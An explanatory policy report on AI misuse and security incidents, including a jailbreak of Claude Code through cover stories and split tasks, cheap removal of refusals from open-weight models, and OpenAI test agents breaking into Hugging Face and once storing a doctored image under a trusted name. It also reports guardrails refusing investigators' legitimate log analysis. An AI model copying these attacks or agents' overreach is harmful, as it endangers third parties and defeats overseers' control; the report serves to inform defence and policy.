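David C suggests thinking of the model as a "confused deputy", a security term for a program that is tricked into using its special permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. Programmers can usually fix such a program, but a language model is "inherently confusable". David C therefore advises developers to assume that an attacker will sometimes succeed and to limit the damage.

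David C describes a simple rule, taken from a public discussion between two developers, that reduces a model's permissions to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. A company would not let a stranger who emails it search its files or make payments, so an assistant reading that stranger's email should not be able to either. Ordinary software has to enforce the limit, because a model confused by an attacker cannot be trusted to enforce it.

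In the EchoLeak case, this would have meant giving Copilot no way to send data out while it handled an outsider's email. Copilot might still have followed the hidden instructions, but the private data would not have leaked.

Filters that search for known phrases are much less useful, since an attacker can keep rewording an instruction. Recording the model's actions helps more, because an attacker usually has to practise, and repeated failed attempts to use a tool may be an early sign of an attack. If the remaining risk is too high, David C advises considering not using a language model for that job.

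Developers may be reluctant to restrict permissions, because people want an assistant that reads an invitation and books the flight, and the rule would often make it stop and ask. Restricting permissions also doesn't help when the answer itself does the harm. Rescorla points out that it can stop a model from leaking someone's email, but not from writing a favourable review requested by an instruction hidden in a paper. Guarding against that requires a person to read the paper.

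### The espionage campaign that used Claude

The best-documented case of an attacker deceiving a model for a serious purpose is a jailbreak. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using the company's programming agent, Claude Code, to break into organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

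The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing their clients' defences. They also divided the operation into small technical tasks, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked. Each task looked reasonable by itself, and Claude could not see the whole plan.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, it spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw and writing code to exploit it, and a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack. People chose the targets and decided what data to take. The group relied mostly on freely available hacking tools, so its main innovation was having an AI model run them.

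Claude also sometimes claimed to have found passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, though that judgement dates from 2025. These details come only from Anthropic, which could see what the group did with Claude but not with other tools.

Refusal training failed at first because the cover story was plausible, but account monitoring later detected the group from the volume and persistence of its activity. Over ten days, Anthropic traced the operation, banned accounts as it found them, and notified victims and the authorities. It then improved its classifiers for detecting cyberattacks.

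The group sent requests to Claude through accounts, as customers do. It did not steal the weights or break into Anthropic's servers, so a better-secured data centre there would have made no difference. Even a developer that met the highest of RAND's five security levels would have served those requests. Conventional security would have helped at the organisations under attack, where Claude would have had fewer unpatched flaws and reusable passwords to exploit.

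The method has since spread. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports it among every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to individuals. These attackers used the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos. Some attackers did not need their own accounts. One criminal group stole a victim's AI access keys from the victim's software suppliers and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Better security at those suppliers could have prevented the theft, but the group could still have opened an account and lied to Claude about its purpose.

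## Removing a model's safeguards by retraining it

Someone who has a model's weights can retrain the model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. They then don't need a jailbreak, which may stop working as soon as the provider adds a filter for it. Anyone can retrain an open-weight model this way, and a thief could do the same with stolen weights. Some providers also sell fine-tuning for their closed models, which customers may be able to use to weaken refusals.

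### Why refusals come off so easily

Refusal training uses far fewer examples than pre-training. It teaches the model which requests to turn down but leaves most of its knowledge of chemistry or software flaws in place, so someone who wants to undo it only has to train the model to stop refusing.

Removing a model's safeguards costs far less than training the model. Rescorla puts the cost of initial training at tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. In September 2026, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, the team removed the model's refusals for about $4,400 in computing time and estimated that people with practice could do it for about $1,200. The original model refused more than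 90% of clearly harmful requests, while the altered copy refused 2% to 12%. The copy did as well as the original on science questions, so removing the refusals seems to have changed little else.

The harm such a copy can do depends on the abilities that the refusals blocked. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit for a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos Preview.

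Safeguard removal differs from weight tampering because people alter only a copy they control. Z.ai's official file keeps the same hash, and hashes and signatures don't stop someone who wants a different model. Removal becomes tampering if someone presents the altered copy as the original to people who rely on it.

### An early figure and what has lasted of it

In an early experiment, Qi and colleagues (2024, cited in Gomes, *The Open-Weight Paradox*, 2026) undid a model's safety training by retraining it on as few as ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20 through OpenAI's API. The attack worked on both the open-weight Llama-2 and the closed GPT-3.5 Turbo.

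Both models are several generations old, so twenty cents is not a reliable price for a 2026 model. The two prices also don't show a trend, because GLM-5.3 is much larger than Llama-2, and Anthropic's team edited GLM-5.3's weights directly instead of training it on a handful of examples. But removal is still cheap, and even $4,400 would not deter a criminal group. According to Gomes, the UK AI Security Institute found in 2025 that a few dozen examples and a matter of minutes were enough to remove safeguards.

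The early result is less informative about closed models today. It shows that OpenAI's checks at the time did not stop a very small harmful training job. A provider that has since tightened its checks might catch the same job now, but the 2024 experiment can't be used to estimate how often.

### Who can watch, and who can stop it

A customer of a fine-tuning service uploads examples, and the provider trains a private version of the model on its own servers. The provider can read the examples before training and test the new version before letting the customer use it. It can then check requests and answers with the same filters it uses for everyone else. If it finds abuse, it can delete the altered version and close the account. A customer who trains the model to stop refusing harmful requests has therefore defeated only one of several safeguards.

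None of these checks is automatic, and some are weaker than they look. Draganov and colleagues poisoned GPT-4.1 with data that looked ordinary, which is a reason not to rely on reading the data, although their poison planted preferences and did not remove refusals. Testing the finished model is more direct, but it can still miss a change that appears only under particular instructions, like the one in the rule-breaking model from Clarke and colleagues' experiments.

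With open weights, the developer has no such opportunities, and one person can share a retrained model with many others. Altered copies of GLM-5.3 were online within days of its release, so people who wanted one could download it instead of retraining the model themselves.

Someone who removes a model's safeguards by retraining it would still need somewhere to run the altered model. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters and needs data-centre hardware, which many users would have to rent. The company renting out the machines could forbid altered models and cut off customers who use them, if it checked what they were running. This gives society a little control over the largest open-weight models that it lacks over small ones, though a customer who loses one host can try another.

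Fasano and colleagues compared the two settings by testing three ways to get around GLM-5.3's refusals in a simulated world. A cover story about a security exercise worked in 64% of attempts. A trick that requires control of the software that feeds text to the model worked in 92%, and altering the weights worked every time. None of the three worked against Claude with its safeguards on.

Vonk explains that this happened for two reasons. Claude refused the cover story, and Anthropic's customers do not get the kind of access the other two methods require. The comparison is good evidence that keeping the weights closed blocks some attacks, but not that Claude's refusals would be any harder to remove from a stolen copy. Cover stories have worked on Claude before, in the 2025 espionage campaign.

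### Training a model to resist

Developers who want to release weights have tried to make a model's refusals harder to remove. In one approach, tamper-resistant training, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker's retraining while building the model and adjusts the weights so that the next attempt does less damage to the refusals.

Gomes reports that in 2025 the UK AI Security Institute judged such techniques still insufficient. The attacker has an advantage because the developer must prepare before release for every method the attacker might later choose. A failed attempt uses some computing time and alerts nobody.

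Delaying a model's release does not by itself stop people from removing its safeguards. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on August 14 and published the weights only after two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Anthropic described the model as released "without meaningful safeguards". Vonk points out that both accounts can be true, since the refusals Z.ai built in turned out to be removable. The delay may have helped the security partners prepare, but it could not make the refusals permanent.

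### Leaving dangerous material out

Another approach is to filter dangerous material out of the training data. This aims to reduce the model's dangerous knowledge, which refusal training leaves in place. Someone who removes the refusals from a filtered model will get an answer, but it is more likely to be wrong or incomplete. Restoring the missing ability requires finding suitable material and training the model on it, which should take more skill and computing power than removing refusals.

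Filtering should work best when the dangerous material is separate from what people want the model to learn. Hacking is hard to filter out because it draws on ordinary programming skills. A model that understands a program well enough to repair it has learned much of what it needs to attack that program.

In October 2026, Moonshot, another Chinese developer, filtered material related to cyberattacks out of the training of a leading model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, before releasing its weights. It did not want to push the limits of what freely available models could do. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of Moonshot's in-house test of how well models exploit real software flaws. Moonshot also trained a version without this filtering, which makes it possible to see the filtering's effect.

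| Model | Tasks solved | Tasks failed |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% | 19% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% | 14.3% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, but removed only about a sixth of its improvement over K3. Its score rose by nearly 48 points instead of the 57 it would have gained without them. Headlines such as AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) are accurate about the cuts, but readers could easily miss that the new model solves more than twice as many of these tasks as K3.

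The modest effect has at least two plausible explanations. One is that hacking overlaps with programming, which Moonshot was working hard to improve. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. The other is that Moonshot may have made the cuts too late. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company built the model on the same base as K3 and changed mainly the later training. If Moonshot filtered only that later stage, K3.1 Pro kept whatever K3 had learned about hacking in pre-training.

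Even so, the gap of nine or ten points provides some protection that better refusals would not have. In their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart CAISI found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from developing exploits or carrying out offensive operations, so attackers hardly needed to remove them. Anyone who strips the refusals from K3.1 Pro gets the model that solves 81% of the tasks, not the one that solves 90.5%. These scores do not show how much extra training would close that gap.

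Filtering also has drawbacks. A security team that wants to test its own software gets the weaker model too. An attacker who finds K3.1 Pro inadequate can download DeepSeek's model, which scores almost five points higher on the same test. One developer's restraint lowers the capability of the best freely available model only if its competitors also hold back.

### The dispute over releasing weights

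The release of GLM-5.3 renewed an argument about whether developers should publish the weights of their most capable models, according to *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favours caution, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also warned about open-weight models with leading hacking skills. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants the United States to produce more open models. All three have a commercial interest, since Anthropic and OpenAI compete with cheap open-weight models and Nvidia sells the chips that people run them on.

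There are also arguments for open models besides cost. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute argues that they prevent a concentration of power in a few companies. Gomes adds that most countries cannot train a leading model, and cites a count showing that only 39 countries host public cloud regions and 30 of those have the processors that AI needs. Organisations elsewhere can download a smaller model and adapt it on ordinary servers, without sending their data abroad.

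People who want to restrict open-weight releases argue mainly that a release can't be undone. A developer that later finds its model more dangerous than it thought can only warn people. This argument is strong and holds even if most downloaders are honest, because one altered copy can spread to everyone who wants it.

Irreversibility alone does not show how much harm will follow. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes about open models, observed on October 6 that more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports Lambert's view that this weakens the case for bans. The lack of attributed attacks counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but a month is short, and attacks with a downloaded model are harder to trace. Anthropic learned of the espionage campaign because the requests passed through its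 own servers, whereas Z.ai cannot see requests to the copies that other people run.

#### Do fine-tuning services have the same weakness?

Gomes objects that restricting open weights misses the real problem, because Qi and colleagues removed the safety training of a closed model too. On this view, the vulnerability is in fine-tuning, and a ban on releasing weights would not fix it.

The objection is right that keeping a model closed is not a safeguard in itself. A provider that sells fine-tuning without checking what customers train loses part of the protection of keeping the weights. But the provider can improve its checks after the first abuse, while nobody can add checks to a copy of the weights that is already outside the provider's control. The shared weakness is therefore a good reason to regulate fine-tuning services as well, but it does little to justify publishing weights.

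Gomes has a stronger argument about the rules for people who modify models. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who alters a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the change is significant. Removing refusals uses too little computing power to count as a significant change.

#### Is it too late?

Others point out that no law can recall the capable models already in circulation. Rescorla considers existing open models powerful enough for many attackers' purposes, and a restriction today would not affect those models.

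It could still affect what comes next, because new models are much better than the ones people already have. According to the security company Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on one of its hacking tests at the end of 2025. Irregular found K3, released in July 2026, substantially more reliable over long operations than GLM-5.2, released only a month earlier. By October, K3.1 Pro had more than doubled K3's score on Moonshot's test. An attacker limited to last year's open models would be at a real disadvantage.

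No single country controls which model weights are released next. A US ban on releasing weights would not bind Chinese companies such as Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek. CAISI found GLM-5.3 about four months behind the best US models on a combined measure of hacking ability. If that gap is typical, withholding American weights would only delay the spread of an ability by a few months.

A delay is worth having if defenders use it. Anthropic credits the limited release of Mythos Preview with helping trusted organisations find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe objects that the same policy shut out many defenders. They could not use Mythos, which ran on private servers where staff watched for misuse around the clock, while anyone could download GLM-5.2 and run it unwatched.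 This is an objection to the short list of approved users, since a developer could give many more defenders access and still keep the weights closed.

#### Would restriction push users out of sight?

Gomes also argues that restriction moves people from services that someone can audit to ones that nobody can. The evidence includes a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that staff were using prohibited public AI tools. This shows that people evade workplace bans, but such tools are often closed services, so it is weak evidence of what withholding weights would do. The smuggling of at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips is more relevant, because people who will smuggle racks of hardware will also copy a file. It is less clear that restriction would make misuse harder to detect than it already is when anyone can download the weights.

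Gomes would allow wide distribution of weights and put the controls in the hardware. Chips would keep verifiable records of training runs and limit the computing power available to unverified jobs. This might reveal a very large training run or an illegal cluster of machines. Safeguard removal is much harder to control this way because, as Gomes says when criticising the European rules, it needs hardly any computing power. A limit low enough to stop it would also stop much ordinary work, and people could keep using the chips they already own.

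Rescorla concludes that it is impractical to prevent sophisticated users from misusing models, and would focus on the effects of that misuse. For cyberattacks, this means finding and fixing software flaws before attackers find them, whichever model the attackers use. Defenders can use the same open-weight models for that work, but Rescorla thinks attackers currently have the advantage and may keep it for some time.

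## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the site that hosts more than three million public model repositories. OpenAI later found that the agents were its own. People have cited the case in arguments about guardrails, open-weight models, kill switches and AI companies' liability, although the agents got in through flaws in ordinary software for opening data files.

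### From a dataset to the internal clusters

Hugging Face hosts datasets and can show visitors the first rows of each one. To do this, one of its servers, called a worker, opens the files that a user has uploaded. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), whose summary Schneier (2026) reprinted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, describes two ways the agents exploited this step.

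One used HDF5, a file format that lets a dataset refer to data in a separate file. The agents' dataset referred to private files on the worker, and the worker returned their contents, including secrets and access tokens, as if they were rows of data. The other hid a command in a dataset's configuration. The worker's software treated the configuration as a template and ran the command while filling in the blanks.

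From there the agents collected credentials and moved from system to system, much like the intruder Wiz traced. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, they ran commands on 41 workers and took complete control of at least one machine. The workers checked a public dataset on Hugging Face every five seconds for new commands and uploaded the results there, so the agents could direct them without connecting to them. The agents went from access to one worker to administrator-level access in several clusters in under 13 hours. They also got credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, code repositories and internal messaging.

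Hugging Face noticed the intrusion through a system that uses a language model to sort security alerts. The company closed both routes, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. Because much of the attack took place over a weekend, it also changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day.

### What the agents took

Hugging Face's account of the damage changed as it learned more. On July 16 it reported that the intruder had accessed several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, and it was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data. On July 27 it reported that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, whose names and files suggest a connection to ExploitGym and CyberGym, two tests of hacking ability. The only customer records the agents read were technical data about search queries. OpenAI added in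 August that the agents had downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories.

Early reports also mistakenly listed Modal, a cloud company, as a second victim. Forlini (2026) explained in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that Modal's own systems were intact. One of its customers had left a program open to anyone on the internet, and the agents used it as a base for the attack. The customer could fix that by requiring a login, whereas a break-in at Modal itself might have exposed all of its customers.

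Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions that the agents took between July 9 and July 13. Most of the actions failed. This period includes the agents' preparations on other companies' systems. The agents were inside Hugging Face's own infrastructure from July 11 to July 13.

### A break-in through a data file

The intrusion was an infrastructure break-in under the four questions for sorting attacks. The agents needed an account that could publish a dataset. They found 14 users' access tokens exposed in a public dataset, but a human attacker could presumably have opened an account instead. The agents took credentials, data and code. The attack harmed Hugging Face, the owners of the five datasets and the users whose tokens the agents used. The repair involved fixing the software, rebuilding the machines and replacing the credentials, but not retraining a model.

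The files in the malicious dataset did their damage as soon as the worker opened them, like model files that carry ordinary malware, so filtering training data would not have stopped them. This differs from data poisoning, which the phrase "malicious dataset" may suggest, because poisoning works only if somebody trains a model on the data.

### Why public models seem to have escaped

A break-in at Hugging Face could lead to weight tampering on a very large scale. An intruder who replaced a popular model's files, and any hash published beside them, would pass the altered weights to everyone who downloaded the model afterwards.

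The agents had some of the access this would require. The 14 tokens let them write to the site, so they could probably have altered models belonging to those accounts. On July 13 they also modified one of Hugging Face's private code repositories, opened a draft request to merge the change, and triggered an automatic process that ran their code. Nobody merged the change, and it never reached a release or the live site.

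Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had altered public models, datasets or Spaces, which are applications that users host on the site. It was more definite about its own software, reporting that it had verified its container images and published packages as clean. Dubach cautions in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that someone may have had write access even if no unauthorised package shipped. The draft code change is an example. The agents also wrote to public datasets, which they used to pass on commands and store stolen files, so the finding about public content covers only material that other people rely on.

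There is still good reason to believe the finding. Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' own logs from the machine the agents had used as a base, so it did not have to rely only on traces in its own systems. The agents were also looking for answers to a test, and altering a popular model would not have given them any. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, told Forlini that whenever an agent sent a destructive command to a cloud service, it used a setting that only simulates the result.

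The intrusion does not show that Hugging Face could have stopped a saboteur. On OpenAI's own research systems, one agent stored a doctored software image under a trusted name because running the image would have helped with its task. OpenAI found no evidence that any other job ran it. The agents might also have tried to alter a model on Hugging Face if that would have helped them in a similar way.

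### The search for the attacker

When Hugging Face first disclosed the intrusion, it did not know whether the agents ran on a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one. The first would have led to familiar calls for the model's provider to strengthen its guardrails, and the second to familiar arguments against releasing weights.

On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had broken into Hugging Face during an internal test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals for the test. Both guesses were therefore wrong, since no customer had jailbroken a model and nobody had downloaded any weights. One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use with its normal safeguards, and another was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

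OpenAI was slow to connect the intrusion to its own agents. It contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but as a customer worried about its data. Two days later, a security alert led it to investigate its agents' behavior inside its own systems. As Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI then asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials found in that investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. By then, the intrusion had been over for a week, and Hugging Face's investigation had also turned up OpenAI's server name.

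According to OpenAI's August report, the agents combined exposed user credentials with flaws in the way Hugging Face processed datasets. This reconciles the two companies' earlier accounts, which had seemed to conflict. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that OpenAI described stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw, while Hugging Face described a malicious dataset.

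The new information did not affect Hugging Face's repairs, because a criminal could have used the same flaws, but it mattered a great deal for policy because it shifted attention from customers and downloaders to how developers test their own models. Guardrails are still relevant to those tests. OpenAI argues that the monitoring it uses on its public products would have recognised the agents' actions as unsafe. If OpenAI is right, developers have a reason to use such monitoring during internal tests, but not to make public chatbots refuse more requests.

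### Guardrails that blocked the investigators

Guardrails on public models hampered Hugging Face's investigation of the intrusion. Its staff wanted to use AI to analyse the log of more than 17,000 events, which meant submitting real attack commands and exploit code. They first tried commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. According to Forlini, these were Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which refused a large part of the work.

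The guardrails could not identify investigators, just as they could not identify professional testers. They were meant to limit what people could do with Anthropic's models, but in this case they delayed people who were repairing a break-in unrelated to those models.

The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own servers, so the analysis did not send the stolen credentials in the logs outside the company. The model helped them decipher most of the agents' encrypted code, and Hugging Face estimates that AI analysis reduced days of work to hours. In another post, Willison (2026) called the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes it harder to secure software.

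One reply is that developers already had programmes for vetted defenders. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber lets approved organisations use its models with fewer restrictions, and OpenAI urged other defenders to apply. This is a fair argument that guardrails need not treat everyone alike, because a provider that has checked an organisation in advance has information that a classifier cannot get from a prompt.

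However, Hugging Face joined OpenAI's programme only after the attack. Vetted access is of little use to an organisation that discovers during an emergency that it needs it. Even an approved user of a hosted model would have to send the logs, with any credentials in them, to another company. Hugging Face therefore advised defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own infrastructure before an attack. It added that the episode was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

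The case doesn't show how common or serious the problem is. Hugging Face has not published how much time it lost to the refusals, and it had the staff and hardware to run a large model, which many victims would lack. It also benefits from the popularity of open-weight models. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, calling for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere." Vetting more defenders in advance would meet part of that demand without removing guardrails for everyone else.

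### Senator Hawley's inquiry

In September, Josh Hawley, the Republican senator who chairs the Subcommittee on Disaster Management, opened an investigation into OpenAI. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that he asked the company to explain its leaders' decisions and provide internal communications and technical information by October 1. Hawley accused OpenAI of withholding important details from its August report and of giving the outside investigators too little information. OpenAI replied that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed account.

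Most of these requests rightly focus on how OpenAI supervised the test, which only OpenAI can explain. But Hawley also wants to examine claims that new AI products threaten human existence, and he cited warnings from Anthropic researchers that were unrelated to the intrusion. Records of a badly supervised hacking test will not settle those claims, though they could help answer his question to OpenAI about who "is held liable when AI goes rogue."

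Schneier had already asked why the authorities were not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. He compared the incident to the Morris worm, an earlier experiment that escaped onto the internet. A reader replied that prosecutors had proved intent in the Morris case and would find it harder to do so here. Delangue has said he strongly believes OpenAI had no malicious intent.

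### California's lawsuit

On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC over how the company tests its models and what it has told the public about those tests. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta avoids the question of whether anyone intended to hack Hugging Face. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and argues that OpenAI knew what the models could do, yet left weaknesses in the test environment and supervised the tests badly.

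The suit relies on two California laws. The Unfair Competition Law, section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran its tests under strict control, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. Section 3494 of the Civil Code concerns public nuisances, which Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) describes as interfering with rights shared by a community or a substantial number of people. Bonta argues that unsafe tests endanger everyone who relies on computers connected to the internet.

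OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, although it had publicly disclosed only 27 cases. This supports the claim that the public was not fully informed. It doesn't show how often outsiders were harmed, since an agent can escape its limits without breaking into another company. An OpenAI spokesperson told Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, that the suit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Even if that is true, it does not rebut the charge that OpenAI misled people about its own tests.

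Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, give up profits from them and return money it obtained improperly. He also seeks a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. YAC News' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face AI agent attack* (2026) notes that the state would have to prove the number of violations at trial. If a court found that both defendants committed one violation in each of 80 incidents, the penalties would total $400,000. The total could be far larger if the court counted each misled customer as a violation. The court order matters most for security because it could change how OpenAI runs its tests.

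### Which remedies address the failure

Two companies' infrastructure failed in July. Hugging Face's workers ran commands from an uploaded file, and OpenAI did not contain the models it was testing. Some of the later remedies address one of these failures, and others address neither.

| Remedy | What it acts on | Would it have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing the flaws in dataset processing (Hugging Face) | Hugging Face's infrastructure | Yes, against anyone who used the same route |
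| Faster alerts at weekends (Hugging Face) | Hugging Face's infrastructure | It might have shortened the intrusion |
| More isolated tests, less internet access and more monitoring (OpenAI) | OpenAI's infrastructure and the models it tests | Yes, against these agents, but not against other intruders |
| Vetted access to less restricted models (OpenAI) | Guardrails that defenders face | Only with the investigation |
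| Orders to change testing practices (California's suit) | OpenAI's tests and public statements | It depends on what a court orders |
| A duty to be able to shut models down (AI Kill Switch Act) | Models a developer is running | Only if someone had noticed the attack in time |

In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI described its own measures and also promised stricter requirements for alignment, meaning how well models' behavior matches what their developers want. Better alignment might have made the agents less willing to attack another company, but isolation should work even if an agent is willing.

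Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23 and cited the intrusion as an example of the danger. The bill would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models on the order of the Secretary of Homeland Security. OpenAI traced the intrusion to its agents only a week after it ended, so an order would have come too late to stop it. The bill also requires developers to report certain serious incidents, including a loss of control, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that this applies only outside "red-teaming or other structured testing," and these agents were taking a structured test. The draft dates from July 13, before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, which may explain why it fits the incident poorly.

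The head of FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for US agencies, drew a different lesson and told vendors that are slow to install security updates to stay out of government, according to a Nextgov headline. *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports warnings from former officials and security experts that old systems and contractors could give AI agents similar routes into government networks. Prompt updates would help with many old systems, but they would not have closed the routes into Hugging Face, because the flaws in its dataset processing were previously unknown and no update existed.

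## The export controls on Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

A month before the Hugging Face intrusion, the US government responded to a reported jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 with export controls, which restrict which countries and foreign nationals may receive a technology. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched the model off for everyone. Officials were worried about both the jailbreak and who was using Anthropic's models abroad. Export controls are much better suited to addressing the concern about foreign use.

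### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to trusted organisations. A person close to the company told Freifeld of Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described it to White House officials and to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy brought it up during a scheduled call about something else. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites a person who said the administration had asked Amazon for feedback.

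The next day, senior officials spoke to Dario Amodei in three calls. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the administration asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model and that he refused, according to Tom's Hardware. Amodei argued that the bypass was specific and much less dangerous than one that removed all of Fable's safeguards. Officials, who had shown Amazon's findings to the National Security Agency, were not persuaded. A source at Anthropic gave a different account in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), saying that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and did not explain the threat.

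The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Its main sentence, quoted in a Bloomberg report reprinted by NewsTimes (2026), required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any other country or to any "foreign person" anywhere. Freifeld reports that Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects that the letter gave no specific details. The company had to infer that the jailbreak was the reason.

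By about 10 p.m. nobody could use either model. Anthropic said it had made Fable available to hundreds of millions of people. The approved organisations that used Mythos 5 for defensive work also lost access. Anthropic's other models stayed online.

On June 26 Lutnick let a list of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier.

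### What the bypass produced

Katie Moussouris, a security expert who sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, read Amazon's paper at Anthropic's request and described it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers collected open-source code with known flaws and wrote new code with deliberate flaws. Fable refused to "review the code for security issues" but wrote patches when asked to "fix this code". The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the patches.

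Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work. But as Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’*, a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the same request to look for weaknesses in someone else's software. In its review, Anthropic also found one case, not mentioned in Moussouris's summary, in which Fable wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw.

Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. These results are hard to reconcile with Sacks's earlier description of the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon", unless the NSA saw something that the published accounts leave out.

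The public evidence therefore favours Anthropic, but most of it comes from Anthropic or from an expert the company chose. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter saying that other models could review code similarly. Their knowledge of those models is relevant, but they may not have read the paper, since Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had.

### What an export control can stop

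Export controls require a company to get the government's permission before it sends certain goods, software or technical information abroad. The law also treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". This rule does not apply to US citizens or permanent residents, but it does cover many of Anthropic's employees.

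Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company, without public consultation, that it now needs a licence. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that the government had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The logic is simple for chips, because a buyer who never receives a chip cannot use it.

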